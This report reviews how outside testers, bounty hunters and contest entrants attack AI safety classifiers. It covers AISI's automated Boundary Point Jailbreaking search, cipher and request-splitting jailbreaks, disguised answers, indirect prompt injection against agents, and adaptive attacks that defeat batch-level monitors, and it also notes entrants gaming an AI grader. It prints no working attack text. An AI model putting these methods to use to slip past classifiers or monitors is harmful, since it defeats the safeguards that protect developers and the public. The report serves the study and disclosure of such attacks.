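In response to these reports, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further on the weaknesses AISI had found. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. AISI found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave without passing through moderation, and more classifier training would not have fixed those errors.

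Anthropic's repairs varied just as much. The government teams found prompt injection attacks, which use hidden instructions to mislead a classifier, and Anthropic patched them. The teams also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and other encodings, and Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content. When they broke harmful material into harmless-looking parts, Anthropic changed its filters. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers so effectively that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of attack. The testers later built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and in September Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences.

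The rebuilt architecture is the clearest attempt in either account to block a whole class of attacks. Anthropic gave no figures for how well it resisted variants of the original attack, so outsiders can't tell how effective it was.

Retesting helps developers find out whether a repair stops more than the reported example. A red-teamer who returns the following week can use what they learned in the previous round to check whether a small change makes the attack work again. Anthropic also found that longer collaborations helped outside teams uncover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did.

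However, each round ends with a fix, so the last published result describes the system as it was before that fix. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that after red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, it was unclear how hard the next ones would be to find.

OpenAI's September write-up partly answers the objection. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and towards the end it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system. Developing one also triggered many moderation flags. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary attacker with that many flags would probably have been banned before finishing. This result is more informative than a count of patched jailbreaks, although OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or the hours involved.

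### Tests since September 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, compares two systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

Progress was uneven even within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers' methods improve along with the defences. If AISI's testers were better by the time they tested the second system, the seven-hour figure understates how much the safeguards had improved. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released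 to public* reports that when AISI briefly tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the time taken did not measure relative robustness.

The 2026 cybersecurity results were worse for the defenders. In April, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked.

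AISI tested GPT-5.6 with what OpenAI called "extensive grey box access" and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, so OpenAI had little reason to think it had stopped this class of attack.

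The subject matter may explain some of the difference from 2025. AISI thinks safeguards are easier to build where a dangerous request has few innocent uses. Security professionals routinely look for flaws in software, and OpenAI deliberately lets its models help with much of that work, so its classifiers must distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones that resemble them.

More companies have joined these arrangements. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing. On the day of the Microsoft announcement, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered new CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI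 does not always test safeguards under its agreements. For GPT-5.5, it measured the model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities, using the launch version and another that refused less, while AISI attacked the cyber safeguards.

### Whether the access produced the findings

Anthropic concluded from its experience that deeper access "enables more sophisticated vulnerability discovery". Both institutes briefly endorsed the work. AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for specifics.

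All four organisations therefore had a stake in the conclusion. The companies wanted credit for opening their systems, and the institutes wanted to keep their access. The reports of flaws are fairly credible, since companies rarely gain by exaggerating how often outsiders broke their products, but the reports' explanation of why the testers succeeded deserves more caution.

OpenAI says AISI found some failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding "without this access and level of technical expertise". OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of access and expertise, so it is hard to tell how much the access helped. AISI's team included specialists in both jailbreaking and biosecurity, and it worked for months.

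Other groups tested ChatGPT Agent with less access, but their results can't be compared directly with AISI's. The 16 biosafety experts used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface, and FAR.AI found its three partial vulnerabilities in two weeks. AISI found seven universal attacks, but it had more time and had started on an older model with earlier safeguards, which were probably easier to break. The groups also counted different things, namely submissions that crossed a risk threshold, partial bypasses and universal attacks.

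CAISI's result is also a poor example of what deep access achieves. Its team learned about the architecture from an early version but attacked the released product, and OpenAI mostly credits the team's mix of cybersecurity and machine-learning skills.

Later tests show that testers with similar access can get very different results. Four private firms could see about as much of GPT-5.6's safeguards as AISI could. The private firms that found no jailbreak meeting OpenAI's criteria in GPT-6 Astra had grey-box access too. The model, its safeguards and the criteria for a serious jailbreak had all changed, and any of these changes could explain why the firms found none.

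The evidence supports the conclusion that inside access saves time. Testers who can see why an attempt failed need fewer attempts, and OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the benefit in roughly these terms. The 2025 collaborations cannot show whether access also reveals important flaws that a skilled outsider would never have found, because no comparable team worked without access.

OpenAI's remark also complicates the case for deep access. Repairing a failure that is very hard to find from outside may do less for public safety than repairing one that any persistent subscriber could find. To tell which kind it is fixing, a developer with limited staff could ask a second team with only black-box access to look for the same weakness, and record how long it takes.

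### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair experiment would use one fixed version of a model and its safeguards, and randomly assign testers of similar skill to different levels of access. One group would have an ordinary account with bans disabled, another would also see classifier scores and the monitor's reasoning, and a third would see all of that plus the policy text and design documents. All testers would have the same hours and targets. Graders who did not know which group a finding came from would judge how serious it was and whether it belonged to a class already on the list.

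The same testers couldn't repeat the test on the same system, because they would remember what had worked. They could switch access levels for a second system with different safeguards, which would help separate the effect of their access from the effect of their skill.

Such an experiment needs more experts than most red teams employ. Suppose 40% of testers without inside access would find a universal jailbreak in the time allowed, and 80% of those with it would. The experiment would need about 23 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level, and far more to detect a smaller one. A developer could get weaker evidence more easily by starting every outside team with black-box access, adding one kind of information each week, and noting which findings depended on it. This could not fully isolate the effect of access,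 because the testers would also be learning over time.

AI systems are easier to recruit in large numbers than human testers. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six AI systems searched ordinary software for 132 known vulnerabilities, with and without access to source code. The design is close to right because the same systems looked for the same flaws under both conditions.

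Between them, the systems found 41 of the vulnerabilities in the black-box condition and 58 in what the researchers call the grey-box condition, an increase of about 40%. They found 36 in both conditions and another 22 only with source access, which is evidence that access can reveal flaws a given searcher would otherwise miss, at least within a fixed effort. With source access, they also missed five that they found without it. No system found the remaining 69 in either condition.

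All six systems did better with source access, but some improved six times as much as others. The benefit of access depends on skill, so one team's result may not predict how much the same documents would help another.

The 40% figure should not be applied to AI safeguards, because a classifier's mistakes do not appear in its policy text or design documents the way a software flaw appears in source code to someone able to recognise it. Che and colleagues' tampering study is closer in subject, but its models had no classifiers around them. AISI's testers at OpenAI had classifier labels and a monitor's reasoning, and neither experiment measured how useful those are.

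## Publishing an attack while withholding its details

In 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked safeguards with the help of classifier scores, policy documents and weekly meetings with OpenAI. On 17 February 2026, AISI published an attack that needed none of these. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search relies only on whether the safety classifier blocked each request, which any customer can see.

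AISI published the idea behind the attack and recommended a defence, but withheld the code, the attack text and some details of the method. This is a form of staged publication, in which researchers release parts of a finding to different people at different times, and may never release some parts.

### What the attack cost

The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), reports November 2025 attacks on two classifiers that block requests for help with biological misuse.

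| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed to develop the attack | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Cost of those requests | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score on harmful questions without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with some further prompting | 75.6% |
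| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with further prompting | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details an answer contained. The averages leave out empty responses, so they describe how harmful an answer was when the attacker got one, not how often that happened. The two columns are not directly comparable because the researchers used different questions for each company.

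The jailbreaks were universal, since they worked on questions that had not been used in the search. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its classifiers. Human red-teamers had found one universal jailbreak against a version of those classifiers in about 3,700 hours of work. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no automated attack that had beaten its classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak.

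Each request cost a small fraction of a cent, but the attack took Davies and colleagues months of research and development. They also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and the search triggered a great many flags. If a classifier flagged only one request in ten, and the company closed an account after 20 flags, 660,000 requests would use up 3,300 accounts. The search targeted only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers added a simple jailbreak that a person had found, which AISI considers much easier to find.

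An attacker may therefore be able to break a safeguard while knowing very little about it, but doing so may take a lot of skill and time, as well as permission to send suspicious traffic. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, who would struggle to build this attack.

AISI's researchers also had more experience than typical outsiders, because their team had been testing the leading companies' safeguards for two years, sometimes with inside access. That experience may have helped them invent the attack, although the finished version does not use inside information.

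### Expert hours and automated attacks

AISI usually judges a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours, which AISI describes as a roughly 40-fold increase. Progress was much slower elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

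More capable models were not reliably safer either. AISI found that models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

AISI's newest times (six hours for GPT-5.5 and sometimes only hours for GPT-5.6) come from hacking tests, so they can't be combined with the biology figures to show a single trend.

Automated attacks are hard to place on this scale. AISI's attack took months to build, but someone who already had the tool might need very little of their own time to run it against another classifier. In that case, the hours an expert needs to write a new jailbreak by hand would be a poor guide to how well the safeguard would hold.

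### What AISI disclosed, and to whom

AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publication. That is close to the 45 days CERT/CC allowed software companies in 2000, and about half of Project Zero's 90 days. Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help and developed countermeasures aimed at it, which they were still testing and improving with AISI when the paper came out.

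AISI published the attack before a complete fix was available. Davies and colleagues doubt that improving the classifiers alone could provide one. They argue that the attack exploits fundamental properties of classifiers, so it cannot be patched like a single bug.

The published paper explains the general approach in some depth, but unlike most private reports to developers, it contains no prompts that work on either company's product. Davies and colleagues withheld the code, the attack text, the handmade jailbreaks, improvements that made the search faster and more stable, and some of the techniques for drawing out fuller answers.

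The researchers give several reasons for publishing the attack. Many organisations rely on classifiers and should know that this kind of attack exists. Sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar, because the central idea is a natural one. The result also supports improving defences by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately.

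To test whether withholding the details made a difference, the researchers watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. They concluded that making it work on real systems would take substantial further research, but they do not describe the test in enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the engineers tried. AISI's post gives more useful evidence, reporting that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help.

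### What several weeks of work protects

Rebuilding the attack would take an expert several weeks, which would deter most amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group or a state. Those may be the attackers developers fear most when it comes to biological weapons. The attack also has to be rebuilt only once. If one group shared its tool, later users would need only a few hundred dollars and a supply of accounts.

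The estimate is for a human researcher in late 2025 or early 2026, and AI coding agents may shorten the work. The UK AI Security Institute has studied a similar problem in biology. According to its blog, in October 2026 it tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and considered the implications for controlling access to them.

Withholding details also slows defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI learned about the attack privately, but other developers that use classifiers received only the public warning and the advice. They can start monitoring patterns across requests without the attack, but they can't easily check whether their monitoring would catch it. To find out, they would have to recreate the attack, probably without help, which would take at least the same several weeks. AISI could reduce this problem by sharing the full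 attack privately with more developers, though each additional recipient could leak it.

Even a developer with the full attack may not be able to stop it quickly. In May 2026, three months after the disclosure, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published their own test of the attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran the search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, then tried what it found on 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it was protecting.

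Zhu and colleagues also measured the "jailbreak tax", the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken. Many jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the model has trouble understanding it. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five sets of mostly biology questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under AISI's attack. The nearest competing attack got past the classifier up to 84% of the time and reduced performance by 10–14%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much less useful to an attacker.

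The result supports AISI's view that better classifiers would not be enough, at least in the short term. It does not show that an ordinary customer could have completed the search, because the test did not measure whether account bans or other monitoring would have stopped them first. Many of the 28 jailbreaks came from government testers and bounty participants, so Anthropic also used earlier private reports to study its newer models.

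### Other choices about what to withhold

Researchers have handled other weaknesses differently, depending partly on whether the weakness could be fixed. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a commercial language model through its public interface. They published the attack after the affected companies changed their services to prevent it, which is close to normal practice in software security.

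Also in 2024, Anthropic briefed rival developers before publishing a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, which worked on other companies' models as well as its own. The briefing addressed the problem Bieringer and colleagues raised, that telling only one developer leaves the others exposed.

OpenAI had tried staged publication in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated unusually convincing text for the time. It at first withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, when delays in software security were often only about one month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed Gokaslan for *The Offense-Defense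 Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and used the episode to ask whether the customs of software security suit AI at all.

The students already had a good description of how to build GPT-2 and mainly needed to train it, whereas AISI withheld part of the method itself, which is harder to replace. Still, the GPT-2 case suggests that withholding something reproducible delays others more than it keeps a secret, so the value of withholding depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

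### When disclosure helps defenders

Software experts tend to favour openness, while armies keep their defences secret. In his 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain when each approach is right. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, Swire thought that publishing software code helped defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code. An army that published the location of its landmines would help the enemy and learn little in return.

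In a mailing-list reply, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected that this made disclosure sound too much like an all-or-nothing choice, and pointed out that supporters of disclosure do not want to reveal everything.

AISI's decision makes sense on this view because the warning and the recommended defence are useful to every developer with a classifier but give an attacker only a starting point. Working code would help developers test their defences, but it would help attackers much more because they could use it immediately.

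Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Withholding the code shrinks this zone by raising the skill needed to use the paper, but some competent engineers who would never have thought of AISI's idea could still build the attack after reading about it.

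Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that a result may as well be published because someone else will soon publish it. If everyone reasoned that way, the whole field would publish everything. They would rather researchers ask what policy they want the whole field to follow. AISI makes a different argument, that attackers are probably already exploring the idea. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this kind of argument in principle, but the claim is difficult to check.

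Publication helps defenders more if they did not already know about the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and no simple remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

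Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks, mainly because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can easily stop people from recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

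Their main reason does not apply to AISI's attack. That attack exploits a classifier on a company's own servers, where a fix would reach every user at once, but an effective fix may not exist.

They also suspected that large technology companies would often discover an attack first, which would make publication less useful to defenders. That apparently did not happen here, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew of an earlier attack of this kind. But AISI could tell those two companies privately, so the benefit of publishing has to come from developers it did not brief and from researchers who might build a better defence.

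### Watching patterns across many requests

Most classifiers evaluate one request or conversation at a time. When an automated search sends hundreds of thousands of similar requests, these classifiers evaluate each one without taking the earlier ones into account. AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which would evaluate the requests together.

One design groups requests from all users by similar meaning. When a group is large enough, a second model checks whether a sample of its requests, taken together, looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks the group and any later request that falls into it. This monitor groups requests by content, so spreading them over many accounts does not hide them from it.

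Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, built this defence in the laboratory and tested it on 35 harmful requests. AISI's attack succeeded on 77% of them against an ordinary classifier, but on 0% when the researchers added the monitor. Another automated attack's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. However, when the researchers adapted the attacks to the new defence, the attacks succeeded on up to 100% of the requests.

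The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary classifier. An attacker could increase the monitor's error rate. The researchers raised it by a further 5.2 percentage points while controlling only 0.1% of the traffic. A developer might then have to weaken the monitor or switch it off to keep its customers.

These results come from a laboratory system built from general-purpose models, and a company's specially trained classifiers might do better. Sabolić and colleagues still consider the approach promising, because it stopped the original attack and forced them to develop new ones. Xander Davies and Eric Winsor of AISI worked on both this paper and the February one, so two of the people who recommended the defence also helped find its weaknesses.

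Sabolić and colleagues similarly described how their adapted attacks work but did not release the attack text. They argued that capable attackers would probably find the weaknesses anyway, because they follow directly from how the defence groups requests. They also argued that developers are only starting to consider such defences and should know how they fail before relying on them. Their case for publishing was stronger than AISI's in February, because they attacked only their own copy of the defence and no company's customers were immediately at risk.

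Companies also have to detect an attack before it finishes. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same kind of monitoring as a protection against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. It concludes from public accounts that existing systems probably recognise such campaigns only afterwards, partly because the attackers use many accounts in different places. A company that discovers a jailbreak search afterwards can still ban the accounts and study the attack, but by then the attacker may already have a universal jailbreak that works from a new account.

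By September 2026, OpenAI had made its safeguards better at using context from multiple conversations and had widened what its monitors can see for users it considers high-risk. Its GPT-6 Astra system card also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, which the company tested on discussions of self-harm and violence. These measures should help against a user who keeps coming back. Someone who spreads a search over thousands of accounts would leave much less evidence in each, and a monitor would have to connect the accounts, or group their requests by content, to recognise the attack.

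## Bug bounties and public contests for jailbreaks

AISI's small team spent months developing one attack, whereas a bug bounty spreads the work over many outsiders. The company sets a target, gives participants black-box access or little more, and pays those who hit it. Software companies have long bought reports of ordinary flaws this way, and AI companies have more recently begun to pay for jailbreaks. A public contest is similar, except that almost anyone can enter and participants compete for a share of the prizes.

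### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what content to allow and what to block. A language model uses these rules to write many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

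In 2024, Anthropic tested a prototype classifier system through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited about 400 of 800 applicants, choosing those whose applications another Claude model had scored highly for effort, skill and ethics. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked at least three. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and paid up to $15,000 per report and $95,000 in total.

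To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, though nine got answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report got answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

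Many of the highest-scoring reports had succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. The grader was a language model that checked answers for expected facts, so participants could score well with very long answers or with answers to a milder question. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged it.

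The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The company then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers.

### The public challenge of February 2025

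From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team, succeeded in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the entrants $55,000 in total.

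The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

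### The redesigned system of 2026

Anthropic kept running bounties as the design changed. In May 2025, it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later that month it moved the researchers to the new Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

Further testing had found two classes of attack that worked on the original pair of classifiers. One scattered a forbidden request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces, which the model then put back together. The other made the model disguise its answer, so that a classifier reading only the answer would not flag it. Successful participants in the February challenge had already used ciphers and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, so Anthropic had early warning of the second class. But government testers also reported attacks of both kinds in 2025, and it is unclear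 how much Anthropic's bounties contributed to the redesign.

Both attacks exploited the fact that the classifiers judged requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. This needed 50% more computing power. To reduce that, Anthropic next put a less compute-intensive classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. In the final design, the first check is a probe that reads the model's activations and needs almost no extra computing power.

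Anthropic had human red-teamers test all four systems. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the jailbreak got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-team requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
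| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage one, 198,000 requests would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that the redesign as a whole helped is stronger, since the three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 requests.

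Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics. The rubrics should have made the task easier, which makes the low counts more impressive. But the lower pay for partial successes may have reduced the counts by discouraging some people from reporting them.

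In January 2026, Anthropic said that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had not yet produced a universal jailbreak for the final system. AISI published its automated attack the following month, and in May Anthropic reported that the attack still worked on the classifiers then in use.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a fresh chat. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the same prizes but also required that the single prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five.

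Because of the moderation rule, the bounty tests whether a jailbreak avoids being flagged as well as whether it gets the model to answer. A jailbreak that works but triggers a flag does not earn a top prize, although an attacker with spare accounts might still find it useful.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI may have raised the reward to attract people who had stayed away, or because it judged that universal jailbreaks now took more work to find. The announcements set out rules and prizes but not results, and participants are not allowed to publish their findings.

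### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan's public contests cover many companies' models at once. The first, in September and October 2024, attracted 631 people, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson recalled that some open Chinese models failed within minutes and that clever red-teamers could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day.

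The next large contest, in March and April 2025, tested AI agents in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. AISI helped sponsor the contest, and the British and American government institutes coordinated the judging. An automated system graded each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 prize fund rewarded speed, first successes and the total number of successful attacks.

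Hiding instructions in material the agent would read, a technique called indirect prompt injection, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Gray Swan therefore devoted a later contest to the technique. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses that contest. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

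Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. On 20 October 2026 it relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection entered its own model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that companies actually put around their models to make them work as agents. This addresses the objection that earlier contests mostly used simulated tools.

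### What hours of red-teaming measure

Companies often report how many hours of attack a safeguard survived, added up across many people working separately. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. In a later bounty, the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier reportedly took 100 hours to find. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of connected work, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours will probably not find it, even though they spend 47 times as long in total.

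The total number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised was the low end of this range. In the public challenge, the number of participants equaled the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried but didn't pass it.

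Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. The first bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour. The public challenge averaged about $15 an hour, and all of the money went to four entrants. Skilled security professionals can often earn more elsewhere, with less risk of earning nothing. Sharma and colleagues concede that participants were paid once an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

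Surviving 1,000 hours of testing is stronger evidence of a system's robustness if the participants were well informed. Anthropic's participants knew the system's architecture and learned which of their answers had passed, information an ordinary attacker would not have. Unlike the government testers, they did not see classifier scores.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty aimed only at a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasons that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at nearly every step. For example, if a jailbreak has a 60% chance of giving a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the amateur gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time.

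Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which they describe as illustrative. The calculation is probably too reassuring, because an attacker can retry, combine several jailbreaks, or look up a missing step elsewhere. Willison's objection therefore has some merit, although Anthropic also published the partial results.

The number of hours a safeguard withstands attack is most useful for comparing it with another safeguard that similar people attacked under the same rules. On its own, the number suggests how the safeguard would hold up against people like the participants, most of whom had jailbroken models before. It is weak evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against a team that has months or can automate its search.

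### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without the company's consent, they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, details of the classifiers or models, or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA for its GPT-5.5 bounty covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

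Some secrecy is justified for safety, because anyone who obtained a working biology jailbreak before the company fixed it could use it to collect dangerous information. Anthropic says the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, and its researchers left some details of the classifiers out of their paper for security. Keeping the test questions secret also prevents people from preparing only for those questions. Secrecy about "resolved" jailbreaks is harder to justify, but publishing the method could still help someone find a variant that works.

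Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, accept that early publication is dangerous. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they object that the agreements never expire, whereas embargoes in software security typically last a few months. They also think the terms leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. This could matter a great deal, because in Gray Swan's contest the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

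Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to underrate the jailbreaks that testers report. Under its terms, Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric.

This criticism is fair, but Anthropic has disclosed some information. It announced the universal jailbreak from the public challenge within days, and in 2026 it published the number of universal jailbreaks found in each version of its classifiers. It also gave some participants sample rubrics, which showed them how the grading worked. Outsiders still cannot check a grade, and participants who disagree with one are not allowed to publish the evidence.

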